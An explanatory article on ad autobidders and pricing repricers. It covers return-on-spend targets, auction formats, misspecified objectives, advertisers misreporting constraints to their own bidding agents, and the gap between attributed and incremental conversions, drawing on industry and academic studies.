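# What ad autobidders and pricing algorithms show about goal-directed commercial agents

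## What ad autobidders and pricing algorithms do

Ad autobidders and pricing algorithms are programs that make routine commercial decisions for a business. An autobidder sets an advertiser's bid in each ad auction, and a pricing algorithm sets a seller's prices and changes them as the market changes. In both cases a principal, the person or firm the software acts for, sets a goal and some limits, and the software chooses individual bids or prices and adjusts them as results come in. These programs already handle a large part of online advertising and a good deal of online retail. They therefore provide years of evidence, from real markets as well as simulations, about how goal-directed software makes commercial decisions for other people, which is rare in the study of artificial agents.

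### From a goal to a bid

Advertisers on search engines used to set their bids by hand, typically one for each group of keywords. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by a team at Google, describes the products that replaced this work. With the oldest, the advertiser sets a daily budget and chooses keywords, and the autobidder buys as many clicks as the budget allows. With a target cost per acquisition, the autobidder buys as many conversions (such as sales or sign-ups) as it can while keeping their average cost at or below the target. A target return on ad spend also takes account of what each conversion is worth, so a $200 order counts for more than a $20 one.

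Both targets are forms of a return-on-spend constraint, which requires average value per advertising dollar to stay at or above a set level. Because the constraint applies to the average, a target of $30 per sale allows one sale to cost $50 in advertising if another costs $10.

A bidder with these instructions is a value maximizer, meaning that it seeks as much value as its constraints allow. Economists more often assume that bidders maximize value minus cost, but that requires a dollar value for each click, and *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) argues that advertisers often cannot supply one. Firms also tend to fix a budget first and then look for the most it will buy. They can check afterwards whether the software met a target, but to check whether it maximized profit, they would have to guess what would have happened otherwise.

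The agent uses feedback to stay close to its targets. *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via Diffusion Completer-Aligner* (2025) describes one common design, which uses the kind of controller that engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. If conversions have recently cost more than the target, the controller lowers the bids. A similar feedback loop spreads the budget over the day so that it does not run out by noon.

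### One ad impression, from page load to payment

Suppose someone opens a news article with an empty ad slot at the top. The publisher tells a supply-side platform, a firm that sells ad space for publishers, that a slot is open for a user with a particular cookie. An ad exchange then runs an auction for the slot. It sends a bid request, with details of the user and the context, to demand-side platforms, which bid on behalf of advertisers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this process. Real-time auctions for single impressions date from 2009.

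An autobidder for a shoe shop now has a fraction of a second to bid. From past data, it predicts a 2% chance of a click, a 5% chance that a click leads to an order, and an order worth $80, which makes the impression worth 8 cents in expected sales (the numbers are invented). It lowers that figure to fit the shop's targets and bids 5 cents. Two other advertisers bid 4 cents and 3 cents.

In a second-price auction, the shoe shop wins and pays 4 cents, the runner-up's bid. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) still describes this rule as widely adopted. The shop's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. A bid of 7 cents would have changed nothing, and a bid of 3.5 cents would have lost an impression that was available for 4. A bidder that aims to maximize value minus cost, and has no other limits, can therefore do no better than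 bid what the impression is worth to it, whatever the others bid. Auction theorists call this kind of auction truthful.

In a first-price auction, the same bids produce the same winner, but it now pays its full bid of 5 cents, so bidding lower can save money. A bid of 4.1 cents would also have won and saved almost a cent, while a bid of 3.9 cents would have lost. Because the rival's bid is not available in advance, the autobidder has to predict the competition as well as the value, and Aggarwal and colleagues note that the best bid is then no longer a fixed multiple of value. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020.

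By contrast, Amazon ranks sponsored ads in its search results by bid and relevance together, and charges a seller only when a shopper clicks, at a price that depends on the next-highest bidder (Zhao and Berman, 2025, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*).

After the ad runs, the demand-side platform bills the shop, the exchange passes the money towards the publisher, and the firms in between keep their fees. If the reader clicks and later buys shoes, the measuring system may credit the sale to the ad. The autobidder receives these credited sales, called attributed conversions, as evidence that its bids are working.

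The chain is shorter on the largest platforms. Meta and Google sell space in their own products and run the auctions themselves, and their own autobidders now do much of what demand-side platforms did. Google's autobidder, Smart Bidding, computes a separate bid for every auction from signals such as the search text, device, location, hour and browser, according to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*. Google gives the example of a mortgage lender whose phone visitors convert 20% less often than its computer visitors. A person managing the account might cut all phone bids by 20% and so miss the people who research loans on their phones before work.

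### One repricing cycle

A repricer is software that changes a seller's price automatically, often in response to rivals. Suppose a marketplace seller buys a humidifier for $17 and lists it at $29.99. The seller sets the repricer to stay one cent below the cheapest rival, with a floor of $22 and a ceiling of $35. When a rival cuts its price to $27.50, the repricer detects the change, computes $27.49, checks that this is between the floor and the ceiling, and posts it. After a 15% commission, which Zhao and Berman give as typical on Amazon, the seller's margin per unit falls from about $8.49 to $6.37. Whether or not sales pick up, the repricer does nothing more until a rival's price changes again.

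If the rival runs the same rule, its repricer sets a price of $27.48, and the two programs keep undercutting each other until one reaches its floor, though nobody at either firm decided to start a price war.

A learning repricer runs the same loop with a different middle step. It tries a price, records the profit, and shifts towards prices that have paid well. Zhao and Berman also name vendors, such as Feedvisor and Profasee, whose software adjusts a seller's prices and ad bids together.

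### Four kinds of pricing algorithm

With fixed rules, a person writes down how the price should respond, as in the humidifier example. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), an economics paper that compares algorithms with human price setters, cites a 2024 study by Calzolari and Hanspach in which 44% of repricer vendors relied on simpler methods such as fixed rules. The other 56% claimed to use some form of AI.

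Demand estimation software uses past sales to estimate how many units a shop would sell at each price, then computes the best price from that forecast. Werner lists Zalando, Zara, Asos and Walmart among the firms that use this approach, combining machine learning with numerical optimization. Amazon says it uses machine learning for pricing but doesn't specify the method.

A reinforcement learner starts without a model of the market and learns by acting in it. Most of the academic worry about algorithms and high prices concerns this kind, especially Q-learning, which keeps updating an estimate of each action's long-run payoff in each situation. There is less evidence that companies use this kind than other kinds, but there is some. Researchers at Alibaba have reported that a pricing system based on a form of Q-learning outperformed the company's earlier methods, and China's leading budget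 hotel group has used reinforcement learning to set discounts. In Calzolari and Hanspach's study, 27% of third-party pricing tools claimed to be self-learning, but a vendor's claim is weak evidence of what its software does. None of these sources observed two known reinforcement learners competing in a real market. The finding that they can push prices up when they compete comes from simulation. Even in German petrol retailing, where economists have measured wider margins after stations adopted pricing software, the algorithms are proprietary and Werner notes that researchers cannot observe them.

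Language models can also set prices if someone describes the market in words and asks for a number. Most of what researchers know about how they do this comes from controlled experiments and a few trial businesses. Companies already use language models in sales, however. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), more than a million businesses use its business agents every week to talk to customers or complete sales, and the Brazilian car rental company Movida has one that takes a customer from choosing a vehicle through pricing to payment. An agent that quotes a rental rate doesn't necessarily set it.

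### How widely businesses use them

Automated bidding is the normal way to buy ads on the big platforms, but figures on its use are patchy and mostly come from the companies that sell it. Google's help page still states that more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding, based on data from March and April 2021. AdExchanger's *Google Touts Its AI Ad Tech Adoption And New AI Max Features* (2026) reported a Google executive's spring 2026 count of four million advertisers using Performance Max, a campaign type in which Google's software chooses the bids and where the ads appear. A year earlier, Google had announced the one millionth. AI Max, a newer product for search campaigns, had half a million advertisers by July 2026, according to PPC Land. Not all of this growth is voluntary, since Google announced that it would automatically move some older campaign types to AI Max from September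 2026.

Spending is a better measure than the number of accounts, but the evidence on it is partial. Karooya, using data from the advertising agency Tinuiti, put Performance Max at 68% of spending on Google Shopping ads in the third quarter of 2025. *AI in Google Ads* (Coussons, 2026), a compilation by the founder of a marketing agency, cites a survey of 1,306 professionals in which half used Performance Max regularly. It also notes that nobody publishes the share of UK search spending that runs through AI-managed campaigns.

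Meta's equivalent is Advantage+, which automates the choice of audience, placement and budget. In July 2026 Meta put the annual run-rate of Advantage+ at over $75 billion. Meta's ad revenue for the quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion a year, so roughly a third of it now passes through these tools. A third is probably a low estimate of the share that involves automated bidding, since an advertiser can choose its own audience and still leave the bids to the platform. The run-rate is up from the $60 billion that PPC Land gives for the third quarter of 2025, but growth has not been uniform. Tinuiti's *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q3 2025* (2025) shows Advantage+ shopping campaigns falling from 38% to 27% of retail clients' Meta spending between the first and third quarters of 2025.

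The usual figures for how many sellers use repricers are about ten years old. Werner cites a 2016 study which found that about one in three sellers of the most popular products on Amazon used a pricing algorithm, and a 2017 European Commission finding that two-thirds of sellers in digital markets used pricing tools, which may be a broader category. The 2024 figures on AI and self-learning count vendors and their tools, so they don't show how many sellers use each.

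### Competitive price, monopoly price and the range between

The claim that algorithms make prices "high" needs a benchmark. In a simple example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. When a seller raises its price by a dollar, it sells two fewer units and its rival sells one more.

A seller that charges p while its rival charges r earns a profit of p × (12 − 2p + r), which for any given r is largest at p = 3 + r/4. Both sellers satisfy this equation only when both charge 4. This is the competitive price, or Nash price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. Each sells 8 units and earns 32.

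A single owner of both shops would charge 6, sell 6 units in each and earn 36 from each. This is the monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit. Two independent sellers would both like to keep prices at 6, but each can earn more in a single round by undercutting the other. If one charges 6, the other's most profitable price for that round is 4.50, which raises its own profit to 40.50 and cuts its rival's to 27.

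Any price above 4 is supracompetitive, whatever its cause. The profit gain index measures how far profit has moved from the competitive level (0) to the monopoly level (1). Here it equals (profit − 32) / (36 − 32).

| Price both sellers charge | Units each sells | Profit each earns | Profit gain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (competitive) | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 35 | 0.75 |
| 6 (monopoly) | 6 | 36 | 1 |
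| 8 | 4 | 32 | 0 |

The index measures what sellers gain, which is not the same as what buyers lose. At a price of 5, the sellers are halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price, yet they have three-quarters of the extra profit, because profit flattens out near its peak. At 8, they are above the monopoly price, and the index is back at zero even though buyers pay double the competitive price.

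### Wrong goal, wrong master, poor learning

An agent can serve its principal badly for different reasons. One is a misspecified objective, where pursuing the goal the agent was given doesn't produce what the principal wants. In a simple example from Coussons, an advertiser counts a new lead whenever its thank-you page loads. When people reload the page, each reload adds another lead to the count, and the autobidder keeps buying duplicate leads at what looks like an excellent price.

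An agent with a conflict of interest serves someone other than the customer it acts for. Aggarwal and colleagues mention that either the advertising platform or a third party may own an autobidder. A platform that ran one for its own benefit could bid 7 cents when 5 would have won, since the platform collects the money.

In a learning failure, the software has the right goal but pursues it badly. Google warns that bidding software that tests different bids on a little-used keyword may perform poorly until it has enough data. The Google survey reports another case, in which one program controls the budget and another controls the return target. Because the two don't coordinate, the resulting bids can violate the constraints.

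A learning failure, a misspecified objective and a conflict of interest can all look the same in a monthly report, which shows money spent and few useful sales. They can be told apart by considering what would happen if the software got better at its job. A learning failure would shrink, but a misspecified objective would remain and might do more harm, because a better autobidder would be quicker to find the people who reload pages. With a conflict of interest, the gains would go to whoever the agent really serves. A goal can also go wrong without the principal changing it. Search Engine Roundtable reported that when Google changed how its bidding targets work in summer 2026, it told advertisers they might need to adjust those targets "to make sure they reflect your business goals".

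High prices are hard to place in this scheme. If two pricing algorithms settle at 5 in the example above, both principals get what they wanted, and buyers pay more. The algorithms may even have settled there because they failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, in which case the learning failure made their principals richer.

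## The goal an autobidder is given and the profit its advertiser wants

An advertiser who sets a target return on ad spend gives its autobidder an optimization problem. Each auction the agent wins brings some predicted value v and costs some price p. The agent has to choose which auctions to win so that total value is as large as possible, subject to two rules. Total cost must not exceed the budget, and total value must be at least T times total cost, where T is the required return in dollars of value per dollar of advertising. (Readers who turn to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues should know that its symbol for the target means value per dollar in one section and dollars per unit of value in another. Here T is always value per dollar.)

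Researchers still start from this problem. *HOBA* (2026), a paper on bidding agents, writes the return rule as an equivalent cap on cost per unit of value. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* describes the commercial product in much the same terms.

Cost matters to the agent only through its rules. Once it has met them, it gains nothing by saving a dollar, except perhaps to break a tie between options of equal value. Wilkens, Cavallo and colleagues (2016), in *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers*, give a deliberately extreme example: a value maximizer prefers $1,000 of value at a price of $999 to $999 of value for free. They don't think real advertisers would go that far, but argue that auctions rarely offer such close choices.

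A profit maximizer would instead maximize the total of v − p. A hybrid objective maximizes the total of v − λp, where λ (lambda) runs from 0 for a pure value maximizer to 1 for a profit maximizer. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025) call λ payment sensitivity in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* and let it differ between bidders. At λ = 0.5, a dollar of cost counts as 50 cents, so an agent with no other limits would pay up to $2 for a dollar of value.

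### From the target to the bid

In a second-price auction, the agent's own bid doesn't affect what it pays. We assume for now that the budget is ample. The return rule limits total cost to total value divided by T, so winning an ad with value v and price p adds v/T to the amount the agent may spend and uses up p of it.

Let a be the shadow price of the return rule, meaning the extra value the agent could buy if the rule let it overspend by one dollar. Winning an ad brings v directly, and it also changes the room left for other purchases by v/T − p, which is worth a × (v/T − p). The agent should therefore win the ad whenever

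v + a × (v/T − p) ≥ 0, or equivalently p ≤ v × (1/a + 1/T).

In a second-price auction a bidder wins at exactly those prices that lie below its bid. So the agent gets the right set of ads by bidding

b = v × (1/a + 1/T).

The v/T part is the most the agent could pay and still meet the target on this ad alone. The v/a part is the extra the agent can afford because other ads cost less than the target allowed. For an impression worth 8 cents and a target of T = 2, v/T is 4 cents. If a is 4, v/a adds 2 cents and the bid is 6 cents. If cheap ads are plentiful and a falls to 1, the bid rises to 12 cents, 50% more than the impression is worth. A profit maximizer would bid 8 cents in both cases.

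A tight budget adds its own shadow price, c, and the bid becomes v × (1 + a/T) / (a + c). In either case the agent multiplies all its values by the same number, which is called uniform bidding. Uniform bidding is optimal in truthful auctions, apart from small rounding effects when there are few ads, but generally not in first-price auctions.

The agent can't calculate a in advance because a depends on future auctions, so the feedback loop that holds the agent to its target estimates it. The agent starts with a guess and, after each ad it wins, replaces a with a − s × (v/T − p), where s is a small step size and a may not fall below zero. If the impression worth 8 cents cost 7 cents, v/T − p is minus 3 cents, so a rises and the agent lowers its next bids. The agent updates the budget's shadow price in the same way.

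*Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (2022) studies this learning problem for a single bidder whose ads arrive at random from a distribution it doesn't know. Aggarwal and colleagues report a method for this kind of setting whose total shortfall against an agent that knew everything beforehand grows only with the square root of the number of auctions. Over a hundred times as many auctions, the total shortfall grows about tenfold, so the shortfall per auction drops to a tenth and the agent can become very good at its assigned goal. The method may violate the return rule by an amount that grows slightly faster than the shortfall, but a refined version satisfies the rule strictly.

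### Average return and marginal return

Suppose an advertiser sets T = 2 and measures value as gross margin, the revenue from a sale minus the cost of the goods. Three batches of ads are available at $100 each. The best brings $500 of gross margin, the next $80 and the last $30.

| Batches bought | Total cost | Total gross margin | Average return | Return on the last $100 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
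| One | $100 | $500 | 5.0 | 5.0 | $400 |
| Two | $200 | $580 | 2.9 | 0.8 | $380 |
| Three | $300 | $610 | 2.03 | 0.3 | $310 |

The first batch did so well that the average stays above 2 even after the two losing batches, so the agent buys all three. It has followed its instructions exactly, but the advertiser is $90 worse off than if the agent had stopped after the first. A hybrid agent with λ = 0.5 would have bought only the first two, because the second batch's $80 margin exceeds half its $100 cost and the third's $30 margin does not.

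After the third batch, the agent still has $10 more margin than the return rule requires. If a fourth batch offered only $10 of margin for its $100, the agent would buy about 5% of it, which would bring the average return down to exactly 2. The shadow price at that point is about 0.105, so the formula gives a bid of ten times the value, and the advertiser pays $1 for every 10 cents of margin on those last few ads.

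The same target can also make an agent buy too little. *GSP* (2017), a paper on search-ad auctions, points out that a return constraint leaves some profitable ads unbought. Suppose the first $100 of spending brings $210 of margin and the second $100 would bring $160. Both are profitable, but buying both would lower the average return to 1.85, below the target of 2. The agent therefore spends only $25 of the second $100, and the advertiser forgoes $45 of profit.

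Both errors arise because the target concerns the average over all ads, while a profit maximizer should compare the value of the next ad with its price. Writing about the tools of the time, Wilkens and colleagues pointed out that limiting the average cost per click amounts to a return constraint, whereas an advertiser seeking profit would need to limit the marginal cost.

### Whether the goal is misspecified

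The objective was misspecified only if the agent pursued the goal it had, doing so reduced profit, and the advertiser wanted profit. The table shows the first two. Poor learning didn't cause the lost profit, because an agent with perfect predictions would buy the same three batches. Errors in measuring value, covered in the next section, didn't cause it either, because the example assumes that every dollar of margin is real.

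What advertisers want is harder to establish. Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists Target ROAS as a strategy for the business goal "Increase profit", so Google expects some of its users to want profit. Wilkens and colleagues describe a routine that they say was common in Yahoo's ad marketplaces. An advertiser tried a product with a small budget, measured the return, and then either raised the budget in the hope of keeping that return or left. They conclude that such advertisers rarely maximize profit, and offer two possible explanations. Companies may care about revenue and margins as much as profit, in which case the target matches what they want. Or return on investment may be a deeply ingrained rule of thumb, which would mean that advertisers who do want profit are using the wrong measure.

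Some advertisers, such as a charity that counts sign-ups or a brand that wants to be better known, may be unable to state their profit in a form that software can use. This is a fair defense of the design for them, but a much weaker one for a shop. An advertiser that sets a target return in dollars has already put a dollar figure on its conversions. According to Google's *Set up and test reporting with conversions with cart data*, retailers can also add the cost of each product so that the software can compute its margin, and a rough estimate of that cost, such as 80% of the price, is enough.

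Better data on margins doesn't fix the problem in the table, though, because the agent there already had the margin data. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Adds Gross Profit Optimization Campaign Setting* describes a product with the same problem. It replaces revenue with gross profit but still works through a target return, called "profit tROAS". The article repeats a claim that early tests raised campaign profit by 15%. That is plausible, since an agent that counts margin will stop favoring high-priced goods that earn little, but it could still buy the second and third batches.

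A dissatisfied advertiser can raise the target, but the right number is hard to find. If the agent can buy any fraction of a batch, a target of 3 still lets it buy 91% of the second one. Only a target of 5 stops it exactly where profit peaks, because 5 is the average return at that point, and the advertiser would have to know that return already. If demand then weakens and the first batch brings $300 instead of $500, the agent with a target of 5 buys nothing and the advertiser loses $200 of available profit. An agent that maximized margin minus cost would buy the most profitable amount in both weeks without new instructions. Raising the target can work if the advertiser keeps checking what the last few dollars bought, but that checking is much of the work the autobidder was supposed to take over.

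The appeal to growth is the best of the three replies. A new customer's first order may be a small part of what that customer eventually spends, and Wilkens and colleagues say that long-term value can easily be ten times the profit credited in the first quarter or year. In the example, the third batch breaks even if customers eventually bring in 3.33 times their first margin, and is worth buying if they bring in more. By itself, this only justifies giving the agent a better figure for v. A profit maximizer using lifetime values would buy the third batch too, and would skip the next one if it wasn't worth the money.

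Wilkens and colleagues also give a reason for the design itself. Firms can't borrow without limit against future profits, so a growing company may need today's margin to cover today's advertising. Such a firm wants as much long-term value as it can get within a limit on current spending, which is the problem a value maximizer solves. The autobidder still doesn't fit the firm exactly, because it uses one value figure in both the goal and the rule, while the firm needs lifetime value in the goal and current margin in the rule. The difference disappears if every customer's lifetime value is the same multiple of the first order, because the two versions then rank ads identically.

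So the label fits a shop that wants profit from its campaign and sells mostly to one-time buyers, but not a cash-limited company that is buying repeat customers. The mismatch can also begin inside the firm. Wilkens and colleagues note that advertising agencies often earn a commission on what they spend, and that departments which underspend may get a smaller budget next time. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a related account in which the department that decides on advertising gives the department that runs it a value goal with clear limits, because their aims differ somewhat. An autobidder that serves the marketing department well may therefore serve the shareholders badly.

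An advertiser that wants profit might even deliberately give its agent an average target. Aggarwal and colleagues cite work by Perlroth and Mehta on platforms that can change the auction rules after seeing the bids, for example by raising the minimum price. On such a platform, the advertiser makes more profit with an agent that bids to an average target than with one that bids on marginal value.

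### Giving one's own agent a false report

An advertiser that sets a target return of 5, when it would buy any ad that returned more than 1, is misreporting its requirements to its own agent to make up for the difference between the agent's goal and its own. Game theorists have found that a user can have a reason to misreport even when the agent's goal is the same as the user's, because a different report changes how the other agents behave.

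*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two users who each tell a learning agent what an item is worth to them. The agents then bid for the same kind of item in a long series of auctions. They are regret-minimizing, meaning that over time each does about as well as if it had always made the single bid that was best in hindsight. These agents maximize value minus cost and have no budget or return target, so the gap between value and profit doesn't arise.

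Users can gain by misreporting their values to the agents that bid for them, even in second-price auctions, which textbooks describe as truthful. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated agents with values of 1 and 0.5 and found that the stronger one soon won every time, as expected, but paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5. Once the weaker agent always loses, all its bids earn zero, so nothing pushes them towards 0.5 and they stay spread out between zero and its value. A user whose true value is 0.4 and whose rival's value is 0.5 will therefore always lose if they report honestly. If they report a value of 1 instead, their agent always wins, pays about 0.27 and earns them roughly 0.13 per auction.

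First-price auctions also reverse the textbook result. The weaker agent has to keep bidding near its value to have any chance of winning, and the stronger one learns to bid just above that. The price ends up close to the second-highest value, and users do best by telling their agents their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for a broad class of learning algorithms, assuming the bids settle into a stable pattern. The second-price result also depends on the algorithm. In earlier work they cite, agents that began with a long period of random bidding did learn to bid their true values.

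In the companion paper *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) call the contest between users a meta-game. One of their examples has two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 0.5 to make. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each earns about 0.028. If one firm gives its agent a false goal by reporting a cost of 0.375, that agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the firm's profit rises to about 0.031. The rival has the same incentive to misreport. When both firms choose their reports with the other in mind, each does best to claim a cost of 0.4. Buyers then get a lower price, and each firm earns only 0.020, less than if both had reported the true cost.

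In most ad accounts, however, advertisers enter a budget or a target rather than a value per item. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, examine whether value-maximizing advertisers should report these truthfully. In their model, advertisers first submit their constraints, and the agents then adjust their bids until none can improve. They call an auction autobidding incentive compatible if, whatever stable outcome the agents reach, an advertiser never does better by reporting a false constraint.

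The second-price auction fails this test. In the paper's example, two advertisers with budgets of 20 and 49 compete for four ads, and each advertiser's agent bids uniformly.

| | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 | Ad 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first advertiser | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to the second advertiser | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

With honest reports, the agents can settle at bids of 0.7 times value for the first advertiser and 0.91 times value for the second. The first advertiser then wins ads 1 and 2, worth 42.1 to it, and pays 19.11. If it understates its budget as 10, it can no longer afford ad 2 at the old price, so that outcome is no longer stable. In the only stable outcome left, the second advertiser bids about 0.22 times value, and the first wins ads 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1, for a total of 10, which is 71% more value for about half the money.

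Reporting the true budget could also have led to the better set of ads, because the example has more than one stable outcome. The false report helps by ruling out the worse one. Lying therefore adds value for an advertiser who fears the worse outcome, but not for one who expects the better one. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) accordingly defines truthfulness separately for cautious and optimistic advertisers.

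Alimohammadi and colleagues show that first-price auctions also fail the test when agents are free to choose the best bid for each ad. If the agents must bid uniformly, first-price auctions pass, although advertisers may still gain in other ways, such as splitting one campaign into several. An auction fails if an advertiser can gain by lying in even one market, and the markets used in the proofs can be unusual. In the first-price example that the paper plots, one advertiser's budget is 1,200 times the other's. Alimohammadi and colleagues also prove that honesty is optimal for two advertisers who value the ads similarly and so compete hard for all of them, and they expect first-price auctions to be mostly safe in practice.

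In *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Li and Tang (2022) build a market of second-price auctions where bidders have return targets and one advertiser gets more value by demanding a higher return. A tighter limit should have the opposite effect. The advertiser's agent lowers its bids, and two rivals lower theirs along with it. Those three bids set the prices a fourth bidder pays, so the fourth pays less for its ads and raises its bids. That increases the two rivals' costs, and one of them gives up part of an ad, which the first advertiser then wins.

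The same links between bidders make results unstable. In one of Li and Tang's markets, two ads are worth 2 and 1 to one bidder and 1 and 2 to the other, and each bidder needs a return of at least 1. The agents may settle with one ad each. But if one agent bids high and the other bids only its values, the high bidder wins both ads for 3, exactly what they are worth to it, and the other gets nothing. In Li and Tang's randomly generated markets, an advertiser fairly often won nothing in one stable outcome and a substantial amount in another. The gap seemed to shrink with more bidders, but large, realistic markets were still sensitive to small changes in the value estimates.

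These markets are constructed and simulated, so they show that such effects can occur but not how often real advertisers encounter them. Advertisers seldom know enough about their rivals' values and limits to exploit the effects on purpose, but they can trigger them by accident. An advertiser that raises its target and gets more value may take this as evidence about its own ads when the cause was a chain of reactions among its rivals.

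Li and Tang find that first-price auctions avoid nearly all of this. With uniform bidding, each bidder offers its value divided by its required return, the outcome is unique, and honest reporting is optimal. This result agrees with Alimohammadi and colleagues and depends on the same restriction on how the agents bid. In November 2021, Google moved its AdSense auctions for content, video and games from second-price to first-price but left search and shopping ads unchanged.

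## Conversions counted and conversions caused

An autobidder needs a value for each ad, and in most accounts that value comes from attributed conversions. A common rule credits an ad with any purchase a person makes within a set time after seeing it. On Meta that time is one to seven days, according to Social Media Today. But the advertiser gains only from incremental conversions, which would not have happened without the ad.

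The count can be too low, because someone may see an ad, think about it for a month and then buy. The more common worry is that it is too high, because it includes people who would have bought anyway.

*Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) expresses the difference in symbols. For each person, Y(1) is 1 if that person would buy after seeing the ad and 0 otherwise, and Y(0) is defined the same way for that person without the ad. An agent that maximizes conversions among the people it reaches maximizes the sum of Y(1), but the advertiser wants to maximize the sum of Y(1) − Y(0). These differ by the sum of Y(0), the purchases those people would have made anyway. The paper points out that several recent works on ad budgets still use the sum of Y(1) as the goal.

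Suppose an autobidder has $100 and can spend it on either of two groups of people. Each sale brings a margin of $10.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversions credited to the ads | 50 | 20 |
| Conversions that would have happened anyway | 45 | 5 |
| Conversions the ads caused | 5 | 15 |
| Cost per credited conversion | $2 | $5 |
| Cost per caused conversion | $20 | $6.67 |
| Reported profit | $400 | $100 |
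| Actual profit | −$50 | $50 |

The agent buys group A and reports a $400 profit, but the advertiser loses $50. The agent also passes up the group that would have made money. It correctly predicted that 50 people in group A would buy, so the fault is in its objective rather than its learning. A more accurate agent could do worse, because the easiest buyers to predict include people who already have the shoes in their basket.

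Overcounting does less harm when it is uniform. If four in five credited conversions in every group would have happened anyway, the agent would still rank the groups correctly, and the advertiser could correct for the error by requiring five times the return. The agent misjudges whom to reach only when that share differs between groups.

### How ads find people who were already going to buy

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) describes why people who see an ad on Facebook may buy more than people who don't, even if the ad has no effect. People who are online more see more ads and also buy more online, while someone on vacation may do neither. As a campaign runs, Facebook's delivery system also learns which kinds of people convert and raises the advertiser's bids for them. The auction adds to the difference because advertisers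 bid most for people they expect to buy.

The bias can also run the other way. If the advertiser asks for clicks, the system shows the ad to people who click a lot, and they may be less likely than others to buy. Comparing sales to people who saw the ad with sales to people who didn't would then make the ad look less effective than it was.

### What experiments found at eBay and Facebook

To measure how many conversions ads cause, an advertiser can withhold them from a random group and compare that group with people who still see them. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports tests of this kind at eBay, a large buyer of search ads. eBay first stopped advertising on searches that contained its own name on some search engines, but continued on Google. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results, because people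 who searched for "eBay" were already trying to reach the site.

For other keywords, eBay switched off its Google ads for 60 days in about 30% of the 210 media markets in the United States, and sales barely changed. New and infrequent customers did respond to the ads, but most of the cost came from frequent customers, who bought just as much without them. The estimated return was minus 63%, whereas a statistical analysis of the ordinary sales data would have put it well above 1,000%. eBay is an unusual advertiser, though. Almost everyone had heard of it and it already ranked high in the free results, while a new shop has far fewer customers who would come without ads.

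The Facebook studies cover more advertisers. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues studied 15 campaigns from 2015, each with 2 million to 140 million people. Facebook randomly assigned people to a test group, which could see the campaign's ads, or a control group, which could not. When the campaign won an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook showed the runner-up's ad instead, so the control group saw what it would have seen if the campaign had never run.

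The researchers then tried to estimate the same effects from the test group alone, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. They used several standard methods to compare people who saw the ads with similar people who didn't. In half the studies, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three across all the methods. The estimates were usually too high but sometimes much too low.

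That result was open to doubt because it came from only 15 campaigns and older statistical methods. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the comparison on 663 experiments from November 2019 to March 2020, using newer machine-learning methods and more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own prediction of how likely that person was to convert. The table gives the median lift, the percentage increase in conversions that the ads caused.

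| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Machine-learning estimate | Matching estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A 5% lift means that the ads caused 5 of every 105 purchases by people who saw them. A rule that credited the ads with all 105 would count 21 sales for each one they caused.

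The errors were larger for remarketing, which targets people who have already dealt with the advertiser, than for campaigns aimed at new customers. This makes sense because people who have already visited a shop are more likely to buy without another ad. The advertisers had all chosen to run experiments, so they may not be typical. Gordon and colleagues also disclose that two of them worked part-time for Facebook to get access to the data and that the third is a Meta employee who owns Meta stock. Their findings make ads look less effective than the usual methods do, which goes against Meta's commercial interest, but they also favor the experiments that Meta offers.

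This evidence is old by the standards of online advertising. The eBay tests date from 2012, and the newest Facebook experiments ended in March 2020. Since then, platforms have taken over more of the choice of who sees an ad.

Many newer systems still have the same goal. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, tested an autobidder that maximizes conversions. *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via Diffusion Completer-Aligner* reports that over seven days, with about 14,700 campaigns a day, the autobidder produced 2.0% more conversions than the previous system for a similar budget. The test was large, but it compared two autobidders rather than ads with no ads, so the extra 2% could be new sales, or the software could have become slightly better at finding people who were already about to buy.

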